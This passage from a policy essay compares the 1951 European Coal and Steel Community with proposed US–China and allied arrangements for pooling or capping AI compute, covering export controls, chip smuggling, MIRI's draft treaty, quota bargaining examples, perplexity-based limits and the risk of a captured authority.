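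The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its numbers for China as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

France and West Germany were nearly equal in steel in 1951, if the Saar counts as French, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If Rosato is right that rough equality led France and West Germany to share control, this gap is a serious obstacle, since the stronger side has little reason to accept an equal say.

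### Six comparisons with 1950

| | Coal and steel in 1950 | Compute in 2026 | Does it favour pooling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual need | France needed German coke; Germany wanted an end to Allied controls | China lacks the best chips; the United States needs Chinese rare earths but not Chinese compute | Only slightly |
| Sites | Most mines and steelworks lay close together | A few very large data centres and very few chipmakers | Yes |
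| Civilian use | Mostly civilian, and arms needed separate factories | Mostly civilian, and military users can run the same chips | Yes for trade, no for security |
| Ageing | Furnaces lasted for decades | New chips displace old ones within a few years | Partly |
| Ownership | Private and state firms, which kept their property | A few very large private firms, and Chinese firms with state money behind them | Partly |
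| Outside ally | The United States pressed both sides | None | No |

A treaty between the United States and China would be a fairer exchange if it covered rare earths as well as chips. China controls most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics and magnets require. It restricted exports of them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. Each country can therefore hurt the other, but under a treaty that covered only chips, the United States would share what it has and receive nothing it lacks. Including rare earths would also bring the treaty closer to the one signed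 in 1951, which put French ore and German coal in the same market.

An authority would have fewer firms to watch than the High Authority, which collected its levy from about a thousand. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that many steps in chip production have a single supplier, whereas each of the goods on the international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59. Belfield also expects a data centre for the largest training run of 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A site that size would be hard to hide, and outsiders can sometimes estimate a site's capacity. Epoch, for example, estimated that a data centre run by the Chinese company Huawei at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. But chips are far easier to smuggle than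 coal, and a customer can rent a data centre from another continent, so an authority could know where the chips are without knowing who is using them.

Civilian demand for compute gives companies in rival countries a commercial reason to want a common market, as demand for coal and steel did in 1950. But a compute pool would give each side even less assurance about the other's weapons than the coal and steel pool did. Steel had to pass through an arms factory before it became a tank, and inspectors could at least have counted the tanks. An army can run its software on the same chips that a bank uses, and it can copy the finished program as often as it likes.

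AI chips age quickly. By January 2026, about three years after it went on sale, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. Belfield concludes that chips are hard to stockpile, because a company that cannot buy new ones soon falls behind. A common authority could therefore put pressure on a member quickly by cutting off its supplies. But any allocation of chips would also go out of date quickly. In 1959 the High Authority could still use coal imports from 1954 as a baseline, but a five-year-old baseline would make little sense for chips.

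A mix of public and private ownership need not prevent pooling, since the 1951 treaty applied to both kinds of firm. That helps with China, where WireScreen traces supposedly private chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads to state funds. The size of the owners is a bigger difficulty. The High Authority struggled with a cartel that sold less than half of the Community's coal, while Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

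**An outside ally.** In 1950 the United States wanted an agreement, and it had troops in Germany, money to lend and influence in Paris. No country today has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing. The states that make the essential machines and chips could in theory withhold them from both, but Belfield points out that the East Asian ones rely on the United States for their defence against China, so they are poorly placed to put pressure on Washington.

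Applied to chips, the rules of the 1951 treaty would require concessions from both the United States and China. Article 4 banned discrimination between buyers, so Nvidia would have to sell its best chips to Chinese and American companies on the same terms. China would have to lift its limits on rare earth exports. Both governments would have to stop subsidising chip factories and data centres, and inspectors from the common authority could enter sites in either country. The United States would give up most of its advantage in supply, mainly in return for better information about Chinese compute. China would have to open its data centres and rely on foreign suppliers it has good reason to distrust.

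### One-sided control today

The United States instead restricts what China can buy. It introduced broad limits on advanced chips in October 2022, largely on its own. Belfield writes that allies later joined and that the limits now depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The limits cover chipmaking machines as well as chips.

American policy has since moved in both directions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, which is older than its best chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the American think tank IFP, estimated that the new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

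In November 2026 the department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries, and the BIS (2026), the bureau in charge of export controls, announced that it was bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the two main changes. Suppliers need a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

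Pax Silica, a group of countries led by the United States, works to secure the supply chain among friendly states. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said then that there was "no ceiling to technology", so the group is not meant to slow AI down.

In November the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration agreeing to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Pax Silica appears to have no body that could overrule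 a member government, and in this respect it is closer to the Marshall Plan organisation than to the High Authority.

### Will the controls last?

American chip controls have already outlasted the Ruhr agreement, which was in force for less than four years. They are also easier to maintain than controls that needed German cooperation and an occupation. The United States can enforce them without China's consent, since it needs only to stop its own companies and a few allied ones from selling.

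But some of the pressures that weakened the Ruhr controls also affect controls on AI chips. The Allies stopped enforcing the ceiling on German steel once they wanted the steel themselves, and American chipmakers now want Chinese customers. There is also strong evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

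The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Epoch AI found that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications. But official Nvidia exports had paused, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

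Monnet wanted to trade away the controls on Germany before they lost their value. But if Epoch is right about Huawei, an American official would expect the chip controls to be worth more in 2028 than in 2026. Monnet's argument would become relevant to Washington if smuggling grew, if an ally stopped cooperating, or if China solved its memory problem.

China's response to the H200 offer is another reason to doubt that a bargain is close. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence, but that China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own supply. If 660,000 smuggled chips were a third of China's compute, the total was about 2 million H100-equivalents. A million H200s, each about as fast at arithmetic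 as an H100, would have increased that by half. If Bessent is right about why China declined such an increase, it must value independence highly, whereas France in 1950 was willing to keep depending on German coke as long as it had rules to protect it.

### The security case for keeping control

Bessent argues that American companies must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says hackers are already using in attacks. Belfield instead argues that a project with a clear lead is under less pressure to race, so it can take the time to test its systems and protect them from theft. But Belfield is writing about a joint project by the United States and its allies. American companies also compete with one another, and could use up their lead without becoming more careful.

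The United States would also take a greater risk than France took with a disarmed and occupied West Germany, because China has a large army and nuclear weapons. The Allies could still have acted if the pool with Germany had failed in its first years. The United States could not take back chips it had sold if a compute pool failed, though the chips would lose much of their value within a few years.

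This is a strong case against giving China equal access to chips, but a much weaker one against common rules that involve no chip sales, such as an agreement by both sides to report their largest data centres. The Coal and Steel Community combined open trade with inspection because its members wanted both. The United States and China could agree to inspection alone, but China would then have to reveal its weaknesses without getting chips in return.

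### Pooling among allies

Abecassis and about thirty co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose pooling among countries that do not threaten one another. Their memo is written for what they call bridge powers, mid-sized economies that have skilled researchers and some computing capacity, but too little to compete alone. They argue that without pooling, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and fall behind.

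The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so several countries can split one bill instead of each paying it in full. The memo projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about 0.5 billion dollars in 2025 to 6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from 3 billion to 20.6 billion. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff to a few shared facilities and receive rights to use the models. They would also hope to recruit some of the most-cited AI researchers, 87 of the top hundred of whom, by the memo's count, come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

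The paper's precedents are joint ventures such as the physics laboratory CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite network Intelsat. These suit its purpose better than the Coal and Steel Community does, because Airbus was set up to build aircraft that could compete with American ones, while the High Authority never ran a steelworks.

Scale is the plan's main problem. The memo relies on five large European computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, which the EU then planned for 2027. Together they would have roughly as many chips as xAI, a single American company, had in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though the European chips would be newer and faster. The memo also acknowledges in a footnote that it assumes continued access to hardware that comes mostly from American sellers. The partnership could therefore make its members less dependent on foreign models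 without reducing their dependence on foreign chips.

Brookings, the American research institute, suggests that such an effort could work inside Pax Silica where interests coincide and alongside it where they differ. That may be realistic, but it would make the partnership vulnerable to export controls imposed by the state on which it wanted to depend less.

Pooling compute among allies would also not do what Schuman intended. He started with France and Germany, the two countries most likely to fight, and invited others to join. Mid-sized economies might gain some influence over the United States and China by pooling their compute, but the two rivals would still have no common rules.

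### A chips agreement and a wartime coalition

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would include rivals on conditions. Members would regulate their own AI developers, keep track of advanced chips and accept monitoring by an international agency. They would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. China could in principle regain access to chips by joining, an option it does not have under the present controls.

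The agreement falls between the Ruhr Authority and the Coal and Steel Community. On paper, members would accept the same rules they applied to others. But the states that can withhold chips are the United States and its allies, and they would suffer little if someone declared them in breach. Belfield acknowledges that other countries might resent this, as many resent the privileges of the nuclear powers. The plan also assumes that access to chips is a strong enough reward, which is less certain than it looked in 2024 because Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s.

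Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that contribute more get more. Belfield writes that a joint project with China is "neither feasible nor desirable", mainly because AI has military uses and the risk of theft is high. These are good reasons not to share a laboratory, but weaker reasons not to pool in Schuman's sense, since two countries can follow common rules about chips without showing each other their models.

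The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) takes as its model a wartime alliance between rivals who face a greater common danger. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain joined the Soviet Union against Hitler, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, the United States and China can cooperate without trusting each other or wanting to trade, as long as both believe that superintelligence could destroy them both.

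If Rosato is right about the Soviet threat, a shared enemy also helped bring France and West Germany together, so the two models overlap. But pooling directly addressed the two countries' fear of each other, whereas MIRI's coalition requires both governments to fear something else more. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and the halt it wants might have to last for decades.

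Timing is a weakness in the analogy. Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance in 1939 and became allies only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. MIRI opens its argument with a remark Churchill made that month. If rivals combine only after the attack has begun, a coalition against superintelligence would probably come too late. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer in time, but its list includes only coalitions that formed, so it provides little evidence of how often threatened rivals fail to form one.

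### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In both, the dialogue's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by or in November. The Chinese foreign ministry also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

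Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed a human must always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which would continue.

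In 1950, France would negotiate only with governments that first accepted the principle of a binding authority. The United States and China have not accepted that principle. The incident channel is closer to the mutual reassurance that Schuman hoped for in his private letter to Adenauer. But the High Authority collected production figures from every steelworks, while the September statements commit neither government to disclose how much compute it has. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still to settle.

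## How much leverage would a body that set compute quotas have?

Suppose the United States and China created a common authority to set compute quotas. A compute quota limits how many chips a party may hold, or how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it may use to train an AI system. The authority would have leverage if states and firms changed their behavior because they needed something it could grant or withhold, or because they feared its penalties.

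### Firms, governments and the rules

The High Authority had much more leverage over firms than over governments. It could fine a steelworks on its own, but needed the votes of four of the six ministers to withhold money from a state. It also had leverage over the rules, because it chose details such as the base year for a quota. A compute authority's leverage could be similarly uneven, depending on what it controlled.

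Information would give a quota authority some leverage even if it could not punish anyone. If it knew where the chips were and what they were doing, it could reassure rivals or expose cheats. Voluntary access gives an outsider only part of this power. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. A quota authority with the High Authority's right of inspection could inspect a company without its permission. But it would still have to keep the company's secrets, so rival governments would have to take much of what it told them on trust.

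A levy on compute would keep governments from withholding the authority's funding. Cheap loans would probably give it less leverage than they gave the High Authority in the 1950s, since the largest AI companies can raise far more money than governments are likely to put into a common fund.

The treaty of 1951 set the maximum fine for breaking a production quota at the value of the excess output. This worked for steel because a firm gained no more from a tonne of excess steel than its price. But a company that trains an AI model keeps the model, and can earn much more from it than the compute was worth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company uses $200 million of compute above its quota and earns $2 billion from the resulting model. After paying for the compute and a fine of the same amount, it would still make $1.6 billion. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion if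 the authority always caught offenders, or $3.6 billion if it caught half of them. An order to delete the model might work better.

An authority that allocated chips could quickly pressure a company by cutting off its supply of new ones, but only if the countries that make them cooperated.

### Cutting 100 units to 80

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when governments disagree. Six states have a total of 100 units of compute. A has 60, its rival B has 30, and four small states have 10 between them. The authority thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, so it proposes that every state give up a fifth of its compute.

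Under the Community's voting rule, B and three small states could have imposed this cut on A. A would be unlikely to join on those terms, so suppose the treaty requires both rivals to agree. If A refuses, everyone keeps what they have. A can therefore hold out for a better offer, such as 54 units for itself, 19 for B and 7 for the rest. B would then have little more than a third of A's compute, down from half, and would probably refuse too. A cut can pass only if both rivals prefer it to no cut, and the rival that worries less about the danger can demand more. The authority can do little more than choose what to propose and provide evidence for it.

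Now suppose the treaty follows the Community's rule for a shortage. The authority fixes the total at 80, and the ministers try to agree unanimously on how to divide it. If they fail, the authority divides it. It shares out 40 units in proportion to what each state has now, and the other 40 according to civilian need, which it puts at 14 for A, 14 for B and 12 for the small states.

| | A | B | Four small states | Total |
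|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone gives up a fifth | 48 | 24 | 8 | 80 |
| Deadlock when the cut needs assent | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Deadlock when the authority allocates | 38 | 26 | 16 | 80 |

A now loses 22 units by refusing, so it would accept the 48 it was first offered. But B gets slightly more from a deadlock than from the equal cut, and the small states get twice as much, so neither B nor the small states have a reason to help A. With the total fixed, no other division would leave everyone better off than the authority's. A could win the others over only by offering something else, such as money or access to its AI models. Whoever decides what counts as civilian need now has most of the leverage.

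Setting the total matters even more than dividing it. If the ministers could change the total by a unanimous vote, they might settle on 95 units, with 50 for A, 28 for B and 17 for the small states. Every state would have more compute than under the authority's plan, and the cut would shrink from 20 units to 5. In a coal shortage, the mines' output limited how much there was to share. A compute authority would have to choose the total itself, and the governments would have a common interest in pushing it higher.

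A could also leave. If the chipmaking countries then stopped supplying it, its ageing stock of chips might be worth only 45 of today's units after two years. That is better than the 38 it would get by staying, so the threat to allocate 38 is not credible. If the authority instead offered 46 to A, 22 to B and 12 to the small states, A would have a reason to stay. But if those countries kept supplying A after it left, the authority could hardly impose any cut A did not want.

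### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed design for such a body comes from MIRI, which wants a halt to superintelligent AI. In November 2025 it published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The limits below also draw on MIRI's *Summary* of the draft's fifteen articles.

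- **Up to 10²² FLOP.** Anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.** The developer must report its code, data and expected FLOP, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** Nobody may train a model of this size.
- **Post-training.** Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025 and make up a cluster of the kind that a well-funded university laboratory might own.

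These limits are very strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to stop building larger ones. The draft also gives every state the same limit on the size of a training run, however many chips it has. In the example above, A's 60 units would let it serve more customers than B, but not train a bigger model. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead in AI.

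An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous consent. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect facilities and update the thresholds. The Technical Body's director-general could change a key threshold in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need the Council's approval. Either government could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

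Under MIRI's design, a training run in the middle range needs permission from both sides, so it does not happen if the inspectors disagree. Penalties also need both sides' agreement, so an offender goes unpunished if the Council is divided. Under the Community's quota system, disagreement could only prevent restrictions, because steelworks could produce freely until the Community's own Council agreed to limit them. MIRI's design is better suited to preventing new training, since deadlock leaves the restriction in place. But it also lets each rival hold up the other's lawful work, for example by refusing to approve a medical model until it gets something unrelated in return. The veto gives the two governments leverage over each other but adds nothing to the Technical Body's.

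| | High Authority | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Inspection of coal and steel firms | Inspectors at data centres, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers, national intelligence |
| Money | Its own levy and loans | A budget set by the Executive Council |
| Pressure on firms | Fines | Pausing a training run, or closing a facility that inspectors cannot verify |
| Pressure on states | Withholding money, with the Council's permission | Demands to give up chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack by member states |
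| Allocation | Coal and steel in a serious shortage | Approval of training runs and of sales of advanced chips |
| Leaving | No exit clause for fifty years | Twelve months' notice |

The Technical Body would have far more leverage over firms than the High Authority did, because a company can pay a fine and carry on but cannot use a data centre that inspectors have closed. It would have less leverage over the two main governments. France could be outvoted on the Community's Council, but neither Washington nor Beijing could be overruled on the Council in MIRI's draft. Other countries would be in the weakest position. They are expected to join under the draft, but at first they would have no seat on the Council, and those that stayed out could face chip embargoes or, as a last resort, an attack on their data centres.

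The gap between the great powers and everyone else is probably wider than in any of the post-war institutions. The United States and China would at least accept the same limits as other countries, unlike the states that ran the Ruhr Authority, but only those two could agree to change the limits.

### Could inspectors enforce a limit?

Governments may block such a body from acting. In 1959 the Community's ministers refused quotas for coal even though all six governments had signed the treaty that provided for them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They intend their draft for a time when both are frightened, and it proposes preparatory steps, starting with limited information sharing and joint work on verification.

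If both governments did want limits, they would still need to check each other. The draft relies on the fact that AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by very few companies, and that training a leading model takes thousands of them. But inspectors would first have to find the existing chips. Counting only new ones would leave a stock large enough for a secret project, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some. Electronic checks that a chip could run on itself are at an early stage, and an owner hiding chips could refuse to install them. So inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

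The limit on clusters leaves a gap even if everyone obeys it. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²². A university could therefore cross that threshold on a cluster that nobody was required to monitor, though it could not train anything close to a frontier model.

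A less drastic scheme would let companies keep their chips but limit how they divided them between research and other work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies record what each chip is doing and publish the totals. In its example, a company that now spends 66 per cent of its compute on making AI more capable would cut that share to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent serving customers. Dean and Larsen think these basic records could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would find ways around them. They argue that more auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

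If the 6 per cent refers to a company's whole compute, it is still a lot. A company with 100 units of compute and a limit of 20 for capabilities research could report 20 and use 26, which is 30 per cent over the limit. An authority might be able to tolerate this error if the limit were meant to slow everyone down. The error would be more dangerous if the hidden 6 units were enough to gain a decisive lead.

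The industry has shown some willingness to report its use of compute. Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk teams have. This would help build the methods an authority needs. But a company that invites its inspectors can choose them and limit what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR.

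### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training would lose its effect over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Effective compute, which accounts for this improvement, is the number of operations a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a fixed cap allows *g*ᵗ times as much effective compute after *t* years.

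Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that they fall about sixfold, which would be about 36-fold over two years. A developer that kept exactly to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match a model that would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty was signed. That is well above the level that only about 30 models had passed by 2025.

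| | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute under a fixed cap after one year | 3 times | 6 times |
| After two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Cap needed after two years to hold ability constant | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Cluster limit needed after two years, starting from 16 H100s | 1.8 H100s | 0.4 of an H100 |

The last row shows why an authority could not solve the problem just by lowering its limits. MIRI notes that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. With a sixfold yearly gain, the authority would have to start monitoring groups of one to four home computers after two years. Scher and colleagues regard that as unacceptable even if it were possible, and this is their main reason for restricting research as well as compute. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills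 to do the research they want to stop. Governments would need to know what those people were working on, which is harder to inspect than chips in a warehouse.

The factor of 36 may be too high for a world with a strict cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If nobody could train above 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would gain less from such techniques and would have fewer large experiments to discover new ones in. A ban on research would slow them further. But progress is uneven. According to the 2024 estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed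 by a factor of about seven, and an authority might get no warning of the next such invention.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute they used. A quota of 10²⁶ FLOP per model would not have restricted most of these models, though it might have sounded severe. A quota on a company's total chips would have had more effect, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

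### Limits on ability

If compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, an authority could try to limit ability directly. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and nobody would pass a limit without showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

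OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers try to reduce in the first and longest stage of training. An agreed limit on ability would therefore be a perplexity that no company could go below for the time being.

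Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's scores. The measure's great advantage over a FLOP cap is that it responds to better algorithms. If a company learns to make the same predictions with a sixth of the operations, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity stays the same. The scores also revealed a change that outsiders could not have measured. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Only a year earlier, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had described growing evidence that pretraining was "hitting a wall".

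Caputo's other concern, that companies would find ways to improve models outside pretraining, has held up better. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, comes after pretraining and does not show up in the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. A table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, shows that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137 on the index.

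Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov, an outside researcher, tried to estimate how much progress would escape a perplexity limit by comparing 19 downloadable models. At a given perplexity, they gained 6.9 points a year on a standard index of ability, while the best downloadable models gained 13.3. About half of the progress would therefore have continued under the limit, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Companies facing a real limit would put more effort into other methods, so the true slowdown could be smaller. Ivanov points out that halving the speed of progress may still be worthwhile.

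A perplexity limit would also require more intrusive inspection than a chip count. Companies test their models with different text and software, so their scores are not yet comparable. An authority would have to run its own test on each company's unfinished models, which are among their most closely guarded assets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks companies should publish their scores anyway, since even the trend within one company is informative. A sensible authority would probably use both kinds of measure, counting FLOP and chips to find large projects and testing the models' abilities to see what those projects have produced.

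Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's plan does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says that it paused work on its strongest models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and wants shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. European steelmakers were in a similar position before 1980. The Commission's compulsory quotas gave it real leverage over the holdouts because most of the industry wanted those companies restrained. If most AI companies come to want limits, a compute authority could have the same advantage, at least in countries whose governments support it.

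### The danger of a strong authority

A body that overcame these problems could be dangerously powerful. When the High Authority considered limiting coal, customers could switch to oil. Hospitals, banks, armies and laboratories all use compute, and few have a substitute for it. In the example of the six states, a government could make the cut of a fifth fall on frontier research and protect everything else, or it could protect its military projects and let hospitals bear the cut. MIRI's draft is meant to limit the damage by leaving existing models in use and allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. But someone would have to decide which applications are narrow, and companies whose products depended on that decision would have to please whoever made it.

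Leaving might be impossible in practice. For twelve months after a state gave notice, the other members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. Most countries would presumably lose their largest clusters and then, as outsiders, be subject to the agreement's embargoes. The United States or China could resist, so the exit clause is much more useful to them than to anyone else. The clause is also a problem for MIRI's purpose, because a great power that kept its chips for the twelve months could use them to prepare a rapid start.

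The greatest danger is that someone might capture the authority and use it for their own benefit. A cap makes secret exceptions valuable. If every developer may use 1 unit of compute for a training run, an official who quietly lets one company use 5 gives it five times the compute of any rival, and the rivals are not allowed to catch up. By contrast, an illegal extra quota in 1981 would have earned a steelworks some more money. The Technical Body's staff would also see the code and data of every medium-sized project. They could test new models and keep the details secret unless the director-general decided that disclosure would reduce the risk of extinction. A government that controlled those officials would know more about AI than any of its competitors.

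Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. A treaty that stopped anyone from building one would prevent that for as long as the treaty lasted. To limit the danger of abuse, they propose a narrow mandate, control by several countries and transparency.

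This answer is good if superintelligence is near and the treaty stops it, but weaker if the treaty lasts for decades, since the authority would have all that time to acquire new powers and allies. OpenAI's leaders argue that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and a common authority would deliberately suppress some of that competition. Better algorithms make the problem worse, because the authority would have to monitor more people and smaller computers every year to keep the same control over AI. A body that started with a narrow mandate would therefore keep asking for a broader one.

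### Which of the 1951 checks would carry over?

Some of the checks on the High Authority would work between rivals because they do not depend on goodwill. A compute treaty could list the new authority's powers and require it to consult those affected within a deadline. Restrictions could expire unless the members renewed them, although MIRI would worry that one government could then end a halt by doing nothing. An independent auditor could examine the accounts. The duty to give reasons would also help, but the most important reasons would often be secret, so the authority might have to show them to a few cleared officials from each member state.

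Voting rules could also protect the smaller members. The Community required a majority of states as well as the support of a large producer. A compute treaty could require both rivals and, for example, half of the other members to approve a change in the limits. Each rival would keep its veto, but the two could no longer change the limits on their own.

Other checks need a court whose judgments both rivals will obey. Firms such as Meroni could sue the High Authority in Luxembourg and win. Chinese AI companies seem unlikely to be able to sue as freely, and the Chinese or American government seems unlikely to accept losing a case of military importance. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it.

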